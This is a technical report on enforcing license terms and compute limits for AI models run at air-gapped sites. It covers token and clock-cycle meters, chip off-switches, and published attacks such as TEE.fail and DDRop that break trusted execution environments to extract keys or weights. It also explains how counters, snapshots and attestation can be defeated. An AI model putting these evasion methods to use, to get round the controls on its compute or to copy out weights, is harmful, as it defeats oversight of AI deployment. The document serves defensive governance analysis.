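10^15 ÷ (1.5 × 10^9) ≈ 667,000 seconds ≈ 7.7 days

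A server with eight such chips that never stopped would need about 380 licenses a year.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long a chip is in use. They are also awkward to cheat, because slowing the chip's clock makes the license last longer but also makes the chip calculate more slowly. An operator running a language model might still gain a little, because the model's speed often depends more on the memory than on the core clock. Petrie also suggests taking several meter readings and cancelling the rest of the license if they don't match.

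*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes counting arithmetic operations instead, so that nobody could complete a very large training run without requesting a further allowance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that a chip could also measure energy use and the amount of data moving through memory.

An unlicensed chip can also slow down instead of halting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND proposal in which the GPU falls back to 1 percent of its performance, so an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take almost 17 minutes.

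### Counting tokens instead of cycles

A model vendor would have to change much of this scheme. A regulator's license stops the whole chip, while a vendor only needs to stop its own model. The vendor also cannot rewrite the firmware of another company's GPU, so its meter would more likely be part of the protected program that runs the model inside a TEE. When the allowance reached zero, the program would erase the keys and clear the weights from the GPUs' memory.

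Tokens are a natural unit because the program handles every one of them and many customers already pay by the token. They also limit what a thief can do with a stolen server. If the hospital's server can process 5,000 tokens a second at full speed, its yearly allowance lasts

5,000,000,000 ÷ 5,000 = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

The hospital, which doesn't run the server flat out, can spread the same allowance over a year at 13.7 million tokens a day.

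The vendor could instead count hours with the processor's protected time counter. This is simpler, but the customer then pays for hours when the model is loaded in memory but unused, such as overnight.

### Old licenses and old memories

A replay attack reuses something that a machine would once have rightly accepted. The simplest example is loading the same license twice. Petrie's chip rejects the second attempt because it has recorded the license number, but the operator may be able to change that record, since standard flash memory is easy to write to from outside. Signing the record stops the operator from forging a new one, but not from copying a genuine record in January and restoring it in March.

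The device ID prevents copying to other machines, as long as the owner can't change the chip's ID. If a chip has protected memory but no ID, Petrie suggests it could generate a random one and store it there. The drawback for the customer is that a spare machine needs its own license.

An operator can also go back to older firmware, which has the chipmaker's genuine signature but no license check. Many chips defend against this by storing a minimum version number that can only increase. But the operator can still install any version that meets the minimum. If one of those versions has a flaw, a chip that never receives a higher minimum stays exploitable indefinitely.

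If the model runs in a virtual machine, the obvious attack is again to restore a snapshot, an earlier saved state of the machine. An operator who restores one from the first day gets back the full 5 billion tokens and the old list of used licenses, so the program detects nothing wrong.

The program therefore needs at least one number outside the virtual machine that a restore can't lower. Monotonic counters serve this purpose, and a TPM can provide them. The program saves its balance in a signed record together with the counter's current value, and uses the allowance in batches:

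```
at start:           if record.number ≠ hardware counter: refuse
before each batch:  subtract 10 million tokens from the balance
                    save the new record with number + 1
                    raise the hardware counter by 1
                    process up to 10 million tokens
```

Suppose the operator restores the first-day snapshot, which has record number 0, after the hardware counter has reached 217. The numbers don't match, so the program doesn't start. Two copies of the virtual machine can't share the balance for long either, because the first to raise the counter makes the other's record out of date. To detect this, the program should check the counter before every batch as well as at start-up. It also needs proof that each reading is fresh, or the operator could replay an old answer from the TPM.

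The program subtracts each batch before doing the work. Otherwise, the operator could get uncounted use by repeatedly cutting the power after the work but before the subtraction. An honest hospital loses at most 10 million tokens in a power cut, or 0.2 percent of its allowance. After writing a new record, the program should keep the previous one until the counter has advanced, so that a power cut in between doesn't lock the hospital out. A failed disk causes more trouble, because the program will also reject a backup restored in good faith, and the hospital has to ask the vendor for a new record.

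### Flash, fuses and fresh random numbers

The hospital's program raises its counter only 500 times over the whole license. A chip that counts individual operations can't save every change, because flash memory is slow to write and wears out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests counting in fast temporary memory and saving the value to flash about once an hour. A capacitor, which stores a little electricity, could power one last save when the supply fails. If the counter changes slowly, the chip could do without the capacitor and round the value up at every start, but this would count some operations against the customer's license that never ran.

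Fuses are harder to reset. The chip burns them one at a time, and each burned fuse permanently records one more license. Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. A hundred fuses would cover 100 of the 7.7-day licenses, or a little over two years. To make them last five years, the regulator would have to issue licenses of at least 18 days, which would give it less control over the chip.

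Restarts use up the fuses faster because, in Petrie's firmware design, a chip loses the unused part of its license whenever it loses power. A power cut on the second day therefore wastes most of a week's allowance. To keep the unused part, the chip would need rewritable memory that nobody can change from outside, which it may not have.

A chip without safe memory can instead request permission each time it starts, using a new random number like the one in the hospital's renewal request, so it doesn't need to remember which licenses it has used. A connected data center could automate this exchange, but at the hospital, where a renewal takes ten working days, a power cut could stop the model for two weeks.

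### Saving licenses for later

An air-gapped site would want a few spare licenses to get through power cuts, and Petrie's design would ideally allow a chip to store several. But an owner can also stockpile licenses in case the regulator stops issuing them. A chip with 20 unused licenses of 7.7 days each could run for another five months.

Petrie proposes that the regulator issue new licenses only after receiving attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. This limits the stockpile to the unused licenses the regulator has allowed. It requires hardware that can attest to license use and a site that permits the report to leave.

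A model vendor could apply the same idea to the balance. In its renewal request, the hospital reports that it has used 3.12 billion of its 5 billion tokens. If license 5 adds another 5 billion, the hospital will have 6.88 billion. If the vendor instead refills the balance to 5 billion, the hospital can't accumulate a reserve over several years of low use.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* proposes adding a clock, so that nobody can activate a license after a certain date. This defense doesn't require a report from the site, but it reintroduces the risk of clock tampering.

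### Thousands of switches in one chip

A firmware check is a single point of failure, and Petrie acknowledges that the 2024 design is vulnerable to physical attacks. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposed spreading thousands of small "security blocks" through the chip instead.

Each block generates a random 128-bit number, which the owner sends to whoever authorizes the chip's use. The authorizer signs a license for that number, and the block verifies the signature with a public key wired into the circuit. The block then increases its allowance. The allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on and falls by one with each operation. When it runs out, the block stops performing a small but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data down one of two paths. To get correct results from an unlicensed chip, an attacker would have to disable most of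 the blocks without damaging the logic they control.

The design is mainly meant to stop a secret, well-funded project that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. An attacker might disturb the voltage or aim a laser at a circuit to make it skip a check, but the attack would have to work on thousands of circuits that could check at random times. Focused ion beams can rewire a chip, but the common ones are too coarse for the smallest modern circuits, and a slip could destroy the working logic next to the block. Extracting the stored key wouldn't help, because the main design stores only a public key. An attacker could also look for a path through the chip that avoids every block, so Petrie wants auditors to check that each path passes through several.

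Petrie would also include other kinds of block in case the main kind has an unknown weakness. One kind replaces the random number with a count of past licenses. The chip records the count in antifuses, which are tiny connections that it can close only once. Daily licenses for five years would need about 2,000 antifuses. But an attacker may be able to stop the count by cutting off the high voltage needed to write to them.

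Another design uses no cryptography. The block and the authorizer share 10,000 secret bits, and each license must contain 50 of them that the block picks at random. After 100 licenses, an eavesdropper knows at most half of the secret and has to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in the next license. At one attempt per second, that takes roughly a year.

Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 chip. The blocks don't help if somebody steals the authorizer's signing key. If an attacker destroyed every copy of that key, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie therefore recommends keeping backups of the key in several places and requiring several parties to approve each license.

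The exchange would be awkward at air-gapped sites. Petrie estimates that about 10 kilobytes of random numbers would have to leave the chip and notes that this may raise concerns about leaking data. The estimate seems to assume fewer than 1,000 blocks, since 10,000 numbers of 16 bytes each come to 160 kilobytes. A security officer can read the hospital's signed request but can't tell a file of random numbers from an encrypted patient record. The typed codes that some sites rely on wouldn't work, because nobody could type in thousands of signed replies.

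### What exists by late 2026

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. In April 2026, Ansari still described chip-level metering and off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, but its counters are meant for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari considers these counters the cheapest starting point and the weakest against a determined attacker. For secure versions, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, then another four years before enough chips have them.

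*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis (Forzani, 2026), implements parts of the idea on a small scale. It adds an off-switch to the circuit designs of two GPUs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The switch responds to a secret-key message with a replay counter, and it rejected repeated messages in tests on the circuit designs, not on manufactured chips. Authentication takes about 1,376 cycles, less than a microsecond at 1.5 GHz. The switch waits for a stop signal, whereas Petrie's chips stop when permission runs out. Petrie's approach makes more sense for a machine that nobody can reach.

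Intel sold something similar for ordinary server processors, called Intel On Demand. According to Intel's documentation, each processor has its own ID, a counter of powered-on time that only increases, and separate counters for the licensed features. The processor can also sign a fingerprint of the meter's record. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the hardware authenticates a license, stores it in permanent memory and activates the feature after a full restart.

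These licenses turned on extra functions and did not affect the rest of the processor. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* explains that customers could pay once or by use. Many objected to paying again for circuits they had already bought. Intel archived the supporting software in November 2025 and appears to have abandoned the program. A vendor that wants to halt an entire AI chip should expect at least as much resistance.

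In December 2025, Nvidia said that its GPUs had no kill switches and that its new monitoring software was optional. A year later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* that the company was requiring cloud operators outside the US to run a verification tool to stop chips from reaching restricted countries. The tool checks where chips are but doesn't limit how much computing they do. The US Chip Security Act, still under negotiation in November 2026, has a similar aim. The text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) calls for ways to verify whether a chip has been diverted, such as periodic audits, but not for licenses that would stop a diverted chip from working.

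### A date or an allowance

A vendor can meter tokens in its own program without waiting for new AI chips, but it has to decide whether a token allowance should replace the license's end date or supplement it.

| | End date | Allowance of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Known last day, unknown amount of work | Known amount of work, unknown last day |
| Tampering | Stopping, slowing or resetting the clock | Altering the meter or restoring an old balance |
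| Idle machine | The term keeps running | The balance stays the same |
| Predictability | The customer can schedule renewals | The end depends on demand |

A token allowance alone is a poor way to withdraw a model. If the vendor refuses to renew when the hospital has 1.88 billion tokens left, the hospital can ration them to 1 million a day and keep using the model for more than five years.

A license with both a time limit and a token allowance ends when either runs out, so an operator who stops the clock still runs out of tokens. The operator could ration the tokens to make them last longer, but the total amount of work stays fixed. The vendor should therefore set the allowance only a little above what the customer expects to need.

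A tight allowance makes planning harder for an honest customer. The hospital needs up to 28 days for one renewal attempt and uses 13.7 million tokens a day, so it should begin when about 384 million are left. In a bad flu season, with twice the usual demand, that reserve would last only two weeks, so to be safe the hospital would need to begin at about 767 million. The right reserve is even harder to estimate for some models, because they can use thousands of tokens reasoning about a single difficult question.

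## Extracting keys from a running machine

Dates and token allowances restrict only the program that checks them. If an operator copies the data key or the readable weights out of the machine, the model can run elsewhere without either limit. Encrypting the disk stops someone who only removes the license check, but it doesn't rule out this copying, because the machine has to decrypt the model to run it.

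### Where the secrets are while the model runs

The weights stay in readable form in GPU memory for as long as the model is serving, possibly for months. When the hospital's server starts, the data key, K, is in memory only while the program decrypts the model, which takes about eight minutes for a terabyte. But the operator can put K back in memory by restarting the server.

Ordinary server memory offers the least protection. An administrator can read it with software, and someone who opens the case can intercept data on the wires between the processor and the memory. Memory chips also keep their contents briefly after losing power, so an attacker can read them during that time in what is called a cold-boot attack. *YAVIN* (2026), a design for secure computing inside memory chips, lists wire interception and cold-boot attacks as physical threats. *More Granular, Less Trust* (2026), a paper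 on isolating parts of a program from one another, cites a 2017 study titled "Cold boot attacks are still hot" and a 2020 attack on trusted execution environments (TEEs) through the memory wires.

With a TEE, the listener and the cold-boot attacker both get only ciphertext from main memory. In GPU memory, however, code and data have to be in plaintext for the GPU to process them, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. According to *CloakLM*, the hardware in Nvidia's Hopper GPUs controls which programs may read the memory but doesn't encrypt its contents. Sources disagree about Blackwell, the next generation. *CloakLM* says it works the same way, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says Nvidia's B100 has encrypted memory.

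The disagreement matters less than it might seem, because a GPU's memory is inside the same sealed package as its processor. To probe the memory, an attacker would have to open the package, which Gu and colleagues expect would probably ruin the chip. The links between GPUs are easier to reach. An answer on Nvidia's developer forum, in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that one Hopper mode leaves them unencrypted, but adds that monitoring equipment may be hard to get. Blackwell encrypts them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). While a model is answering, these links mostly carry intermediate results, so they probably expose the customer's data more than the vendor's weights.

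The CPU is the weaker point. Nvidia's protection requires a CPU with its own TEE, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). In the start-up process described earlier, the protected virtual machine on the CPU unwraps K, decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPUs. Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who compromises this virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

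### TEE.fail

Researchers had long known that an attacker could spy on the memory of such a CPU, but they thought the equipment was expensive. One earlier estimate was around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues did it for under $1,000 in *TEE.fail*, an attack they disclosed in October 2025 and summarized in a 2026 poster for an IEEE security conference. Their device is an interposer, a small board that sits between a memory module and its socket and lets them record the encrypted traffic. They bought the parts secondhand and assembled the board with tweezers and simple soldering irons.

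The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Few people have both in a public cloud, but the hospital's system administrator does.

TEE.fail exploits the way that server processors encrypt memory:

ciphertext = Encrypt(memory key, address, data)

If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, it produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't decrypt the ciphertext but can recognize repeats. When a calculation with a secret key uses only a few possible values, recognizing them can be enough to reconstruct the key. Intel's older SGX for personal computers changed the ciphertext with every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave this up on servers while raising the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The servers with enough protected memory for a large model therefore have the weaker encryption.

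On Intel machines, the researchers extracted the key that certifies a processor's attestations. The machines were fully updated and had the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest level of trust. With the key, the researchers could sign a statement that a program was running in a TEE when it had no protection. One forged statement contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from standard cryptographic software inside a protected virtual machine. AMD's feature for hiding ciphertext from the hypervisor doesn't hide it from a device on the memory wires.

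Without breaking into an Nvidia GPU, the researchers forged the CPU's half of the evidence and presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. This let them run AI workloads outside any TEE while passing the check. A key broker that relied on this evidence would send the data key to an unprotected program, and nothing in the evidence would look wrong.

The researchers also obtained the master key of a working application, a blockchain system called Secret. All of Secret's validating computers share this key, so the researchers needed to extract only one computer's private key to get it. An AI vendor avoids this kind of loss by giving each customer a separate data key.

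Chuang and colleagues do not report stealing a model's weights, but HyperTheft, a 2024 attack, extracted model weights by analyzing ciphertext, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk. A vendor would be unwise to assume that such methods can extract only short keys.

### From WireTap to DDRop

TEE.fail grew out of WireTap, which the same group had disclosed weeks earlier. The Hacker News (2025) reported that WireTap extracted an attestation key from an Intel SGX machine "in fully trusted status", also by recording memory traffic. Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham at about the same time. Its interposer, which costs around $50, interferes with the memory instead of only recording traffic. According to SecurityWeek, the attack lets an attacker read SGX memory and breaks AMD's attestation on fully patched systems. Both attacks worked only on DDR4,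 an older type of server memory, so vendors could at first hope that newer servers were safe.

| Attack | Disclosed | Memory | What the device does |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Records encrypted traffic |
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Redirects memory addresses |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Records encrypted traffic |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Discards selected writes |

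*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) extended active interference to DDR5, using an interposer whose parts cost $159. An attacker needs one brief visit to install it and can do everything else in software, again assuming the attacker controls the operating system. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which somebody might notice, but this one runs at full speed.

DDRop exploits a lack of freshness, meaning that the processor can tell whether data in memory is properly encrypted but not whether it is the latest version. If the device discards a write, the old value remains, and the processor later reads it as current. A license program keeps its token balance in this kind of memory while it runs, so a stale value could undo a subtraction. The researchers did not test a license meter, but vendors should probably not assume one would be safe.

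In Intel TDX's default mode, the researchers used discarded writes to switch another protected virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory in readable form, and restore the machine without any sign of tampering. A stronger optional mode blocks that attack but still lets attackers start their own virtual machine and give it the attested fingerprint of a trusted one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that no interposer had previously broken the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

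Some attacks don't require physical access to the machine. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that lets a malicious hypervisor read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors with software alone. As its title suggests, a machine can prove it has the latest updates and still be insecure.

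### Out of scope

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that such physical attacks remain out of scope, and lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason. Both companies had responded to WireTap and Battering RAM in the same way, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

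Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is the threat these products should protect against. There are grounds for this objection in the marketing, since Nertney and Mandakolathur write that confidential computing secures software against a system's owners and operators. The chipmakers' exclusion of physical attacks is at least consistent for a cloud, where guards and cameras protect the building and the TEE protects against software attacks. But for a vendor that ships a model to someone else's building, that exclusion removes the main reason to buy a TEE.

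An update won't change this for existing processors. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel told them it can't alter the memory encryption engine through microcode, the low-level code that a processor maker can update. They expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) also considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix, partly because the older, stronger encryption reduced performance too much.

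In October 2026, Intel announced that it would drop SGX after its Diamond Rapids processors and concentrate on TDX. The move doesn't solve the problem by itself, because TEE.fail and DDRop both work against TDX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* lists additions such as trusted connections to other devices and encryption that resists quantum computers, but these are useful for other reasons. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises a single protected domain across the 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs of its Vera Rubin racks, but this vendor description doesn't cover how the CPUs' memory would hold up against an interposer.

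### What changes behind an air gap

An air-gapped site has all the conditions for these attacks in one building, and the customer can take as long as it wants. An attack that requires "brief" access to a cloud server could take weeks of trial and error here without the vendor or anyone else outside finding out, even if the attempts repeatedly crash the server.

A machine can also remain trusted after somebody breaks into it. Its chipmaker can revoke its certificates, but Sakurai notes that this first requires a report and may then take time. In SGX.Fail, a 2022 case in Unmitigated Risk's timeline, vulnerable machines kept their trusted status for months after the flaws became public. Those machines could at least receive a new revocation list, whereas a disconnected key server has only the list somebody last carried in.

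Patches arrive late for the same reason. Gu and colleagues list many flaws in Intel's and AMD's protected virtual machines and say that fixing them requires timely firmware updates. At the hospital, an update has to wait for a disk, a scan and a maintenance date. An operator who wants to exploit a flaw can also choose not to install the patch.

Short license terms help get patches installed, because the vendor can refuse to renew until the site updates its firmware. A site with a one-year license could run vulnerable firmware for up to a year before that check, compared with about three months under a 90-day license. But this works only if the attestation is genuine. An operator who has extracted the server's attestation key can falsely report approved software and the latest firmware, and the vendor will then send the next wrapping key, which can unwrap K, to a program the operator controls.

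### Guards, cases, lists and lawsuits

None of this means that a typical customer will steal its model. Sakurai argues that a closely guarded machine is much harder to attack, and many air-gapped sites are well guarded. Someone who brought a soldered circuit board into a classified computer room would be taking a serious risk. Requiring two people to be present whenever anyone opens a server would stop most lone attackers. But De Meulemeester and colleagues list other ways to gain access, including tampering with memory modules during shipping and government compulsion. Guards also take orders from the customer, so they offer no protection if its management wants the weights.

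A tamper-responding case can also defend against the management. Every interposer has to go between a memory module and its socket, so someone must open the server. TEE.fail takes three minutes according to Schneier on Security, and about 15 according to *Physical integrity*. A case that erases its keys and cuts the power as soon as it opens would act faster than either. The air-gapped Gemini server already turns itself off when it detects an intrusion, according to its supplier. The sensors need a battery, or a thief could open the case while the server is unplugged. A hospital would have to accept that replacing a faulty memory module might leave it without the model until the vendor sends new keys.

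Some chips have built-in tamper protection. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* reports that in November 2026 AMD announced versions of its Versal chips designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks. These are specialized processors, not the CPUs used in GPU servers. A vendor could have such a chip do all the decryption, so that K never enters the server's main memory. This would protect the key well, but the chip would still have to send the decrypted weights to hardware that can run them.

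Lists of approved machines became popular after TEE.fail. Every server processor with a TEE has a unique ID. In Sakurai's design, an organization signs a certificate for the ID of each machine it manages, and whoever checks an attestation also checks that the ID is on the list. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds. Intel offers a similar system for its own processors, and AMD has one that is mainly for cloud providers. With such a list, an attacker who extracts a key from a hobbyist's server can't use it to impersonate a machine in a guarded data center, because the key is still linked to the ID of the chip it came from.

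An AI vendor can easily keep such a list, since it already records each machine before delivery. The list would stop a stranger from requesting the hospital's license with a forged attestation. It wouldn't stop the hospital's own administrator, who can extract the key from the listed server and forge reports with the correct ID. Sakurai excludes this case and makes the organization responsible for its own physical security. An AI vendor can't rely on that, because the customer holding the machine may be the one extracting the key.

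The threat of legal action is probably the best protection against an ordinary company, which the vendor can identify and sue. A bank that ran extracted weights would need to keep every employee quiet for years. The threat is weaker against a government, which may be able to ignore a foreign court, and against an employee who sells a copy anonymously. If every customer has the same weights, a copy that turns up online doesn't show who leaked it. A vendor could make small, harmless changes to each customer's weights, which would identify the source if the thief couldn't find and remove them. This would add little work if the vendor already encrypts a separate copy for each customer.

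### Three thefts and an expiry date

Once someone has readable weights, refusing to issue license 5 does not stop them from using the model. A short license term can only reduce the time available for extraction, and how much that helps depends on the thief.

Suppose thieves take the hospital's server while it is off, on day 47 of its 90-day license. If an employee has to supply a long key at each start, the expiry date hardly matters because the thieves don't have it. A short PIN would be a poor substitute. *Hello Again* (2026) describes a physical attack that aims to guess Windows PINs by brute force. It targets the flash-memory counters that Intel and AMD systems use to prevent rollback. The researchers attacked a laptop's main board, but the same principle applies wherever a counter limits the number of guesses.

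If the server unlocks itself, the thieves have a working model and 43 days left on the license, compared with 318 on a one-year license. The shorter license might stop amateurs, who would first have to get an interposer and learn to use it, but it would make little difference to an experienced team with the equipment ready. A server that is off also can't erase its sealed key on day 90. When the thieves next switch it on, the only obstacle is the date check, which relies on a clock in their possession.

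A running server holds decrypted weights, but thieves would find it difficult to move without cutting its power, because an eight-GPU server can draw around 10 kilowatts. As soon as they unplug it, the GPU memory starts to lose its contents. The main memory may keep some data a little longer, but the TEE has encrypted it with a key that the processor loses at power-off. The thieves would then be in the same position as if they had stolen the server while it was off.

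In the more realistic version, an army or a government agency, for example, takes over the building and leaves the server on. The new occupants can use the model at once and take their time extracting it. If the vendor learns of the seizure, it can refuse to renew the license. Occupiers who can't extract the weights or fool the clock then lose the model when the term ends, which with a 90-day license is on average 45 days after the seizure. An expiry date helps most against this kind of theft, because the attacker holds the machine but may lack the skill to break it.

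An insider with months of access is the hardest case. This person doesn't have to hurry before the license expires, because the hospital keeps renewing it. Assume, purely for illustration, that an insider has a 2 percent chance of success in any month. The chance over a year is

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 21.5 percent

and it is the same whether the vendor issues one annual license or twelve monthly ones. Over five years it rises to about 70 percent.

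Shorter terms matter only if the vendor becomes suspicious and stops renewing. If that happens after six months, a monthly license ends at most a month later, and the insider's total chance of success is about 13 percent. With an annual license, the chance is still 21.5 percent. But an air-gapped site gives the vendor very few reasons for suspicion. The usage figures in the renewal request come from the machine the insider is attacking, and a successful extraction uses no tokens.

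## Why license terms grow longer and keys become perpetual

A short term gives the vendor more occasions to withdraw a model, but every renewal is also an occasion for an honest customer to miss a deadline and lose the model by accident. A small calculation shows how tightly the two are linked. Let N be the number of customer sites, T the term in days, and p the chance that a site misses any one renewal:

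expected stoppages per year = N × (365 / T) × p

average overrun = T / 2

The overrun is the time that a copy keeps working after the vendor has decided to withdraw it. For 200 sites and p = 0.5 percent, the results are:

| Term | Renewals per year, all sites | Stoppages per year | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2,433 | 12 | 15 days |
| 90 days | 811 | 4 | 45 days |
| 180 days | 406 | 2 | 90 days |
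| One year | 200 | 1 | 182 days |
| Five years | 40 | 0.2 | 912 days |

The last two columns always multiply to about 182 because T cancels out. A vendor that only lengthens the term gets fewer stoppages but a proportionally longer overrun. To improve both, it has to lower p.

The 200 sites and the 0.5 percent are illustrative. A site with two trained administrators and a good calendar would do better, and one that changes its servers only every second Tuesday would probably do worse. If sites notice only at expiry and then need two weeks to renew, 12 stoppages add up to about 170 days without the model across all sites, compared with 14 days under one-year terms. The overrun of T/2 is also a favorable case for the vendor, because it assumes an accurate clock, no extracted keys and no license signed weeks before it takes effect.

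### Two large outages and a small one

On 12 August 2008, many companies could no longer start virtual machines on VMware's ESX 3.5 Update 2, the software that ran their servers. AusCERT's *VMware ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 patch causing error* (2008) reproduces the message in the log: "This product has expired." According to VMware's *Unable to Power On virtual machine*, the company had mistakenly left a build timeout in the finished product. A build timeout is an end date that developers write into test versions of a program, so the software stopped working even though nobody had missed a renewal.

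Lowe (2008), in *Apparent Date/Time Issue With Update 2*, explained that virtual machines already running should have been fine. But staff couldn't start others or move running ones to a different server. This complicated the repair, because installing a patch normally meant moving the virtual machines away or switching them off first. ntpro.nl's *VMware is experiencing a delay in releasing the new version of ESX/ESXi* relayed VMware's apology and new target date of 14 August. Lowe's stopgap began with turning off network time, presumably so that administrators could set a false date, which an expiry check is supposed to prevent.

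The British mobile network O2 lost its data services at 4:30 a.m. on 6 December 2018, according to the telecoms regulator Ofcom. The outage lasted nearly 24 hours, and the same fault affected people in more than 11 countries, according to Daffron and Quantrill's *Expired certificates to blame in O2 outage* (2018), which puts the number of O2 customers affected at 25 million. ITPro's *O2 outage* gives 32 million, which probably includes customers of other brands that use O2's network. Ericsson had supplied the software, and its first analysis pointed to an expired certificate in two versions of it, according to IT-Online's *Ericsson working to restore O2 services in the UK* (2018).

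ITPro's article gives "expired software licenses" as the cause in one line and expired certificates in another. The two are easy to confuse because both are signed files with an end date. A license grants permission to use a product, while a certificate confirms a machine's identity. When a certificate expires, other machines stop trusting the connection, even if the owner has paid in full.

Licensing systems often contain both licenses and certificates, which can expire at different times. On connected products from the network equipment maker Cisco, a license authorization lasts 90 days, while the certificate that identifies the device lasts a year. An AI server with a perpetual license could therefore still fail when a forgotten certificate expires.

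Neither outage began with a customer missing a license renewal, so they can't be used to estimate p. But they do show a risk that the model leaves out. The model treats stoppages as independent, while a wrong date in a shared program stops every copy on the same morning. An AI vendor with 200 air-gapped sites would then have 200 customers waiting for a disk.

The NetApp shutdown of May 2025 is more recent and was an actual license expiry, though it affected only one customer's system. Besides forgetfulness, p includes vendor mistakes and software changes that can make a renewal fail.

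Longer terms may also raise p. Limoncelli (2018), in *Was the root cause of the O2 outage really an expired certificate?*, listed several contributing factors, including that staff renew certificates so rarely that they aren't good at it. A site that renews once a year lacks the routine of monthly renewal, and the person who did it last time may have left. If p were 3 percent for annual renewals, the 200 sites would have six stoppages a year instead of one, which is still half the figure for monthly terms. Annual terms would cause more stoppages than monthly ones only if p rose above 6 percent.

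### Who wants a longer term

The model can also suggest a best term if somebody puts prices on its parts. Let c be the cost of handling one renewal, s the cost of one stoppage, w the number of times per year that the vendor needs to withdraw the model from an average site, and h the harm for each day that a withdrawn copy keeps working. The yearly cost per site is

(365 / T) × (c + p × s) + w × h × T / 2

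and it is lowest when

T = √(730 × (c + p × s) / (w × h))

If a renewal costs $500, a stoppage costs $100,000, there is one withdrawal per 50 sites each year, and harm is $1,000 per day, the best term is 191 days. Raising the cost of a stoppage to $1 million lengthens it to 448 days. If a stoppage still costs $100,000 but the vendor thinks withdrawals are ten times rarer, the best term is 604 days. As w approaches zero, the best term grows without limit, so a vendor that never expects to withdraw a model has no reason other than collecting fees to prefer any end date to a perpetual license.

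The prices are invented, but the formula helps explain why license terms tend to get longer. Customers and vendors see the cost of renewals every month. Withdrawals may not happen for years, and much of the harm from a dangerous copy would fall on people outside the negotiation.

Most of the burden of renewing falls on customers. They supply the courier, the disk scans and the maintenance window, and they lose the service if something goes wrong. A hospital or an emergency service may also have to show that its systems will keep running through a crisis, when a renewal is least likely to go smoothly. Some customers will worry about the vendor going bankrupt, since a defunct company can't sign the next license. They would then have only until their current license expired to find a replacement, which is 45 days on average with a 90-day term and six months with a one-year term.

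Vendors also have reasons to agree to longer terms. With 200 sites on monthly terms, a vendor has to check and sign about ten requests every working day and take calls from administrators whose file won't load. A stoppage can also lead to a compensation claim against the supplier. After the 2018 outage, O2 sought tens of millions of pounds from Ericsson, according to ITPro. And if a competitor offers a perpetual license, a vendor that insists on 90 days may lose a sale this quarter to guard against something that might happen in three years, and its sales department will probably care more about the sale.

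### Cisco's permanent licenses

Cisco publishes its full range of licensing arrangements, which show how a vendor relaxes its terms for isolated networks. Its connected products normally report their license use every 30 days. On isolated networks, customers can run a local license server and exchange files with Cisco by hand. If that server is out of contact for a year, Cisco automatically de-registers the devices that depend on it, according to *Software Smart Licensing and Smart Accounts* (2025).

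Sites where even this is impractical can use license reservation. An administrator copies a request code from the device into Cisco's website and copies an authorization code back, after which no further contact is necessary. Cisco's *Reserve Licenses* explains that Cisco can also install the code before the device leaves the factory, so the customer never has to exchange codes.

Two kinds of reservation have similar names that are easy to confuse. Specific License Reservation ties chosen licenses to one device until someone changes or removes the reservation. The licenses may be perpetual or have an end date, which the authorization code includes. The Universal Permanent License, available for Cisco's firewalls, allows what Cisco calls "perpetual, unlimited use" of the supported products. Cisco collects no telemetry from these deployments.

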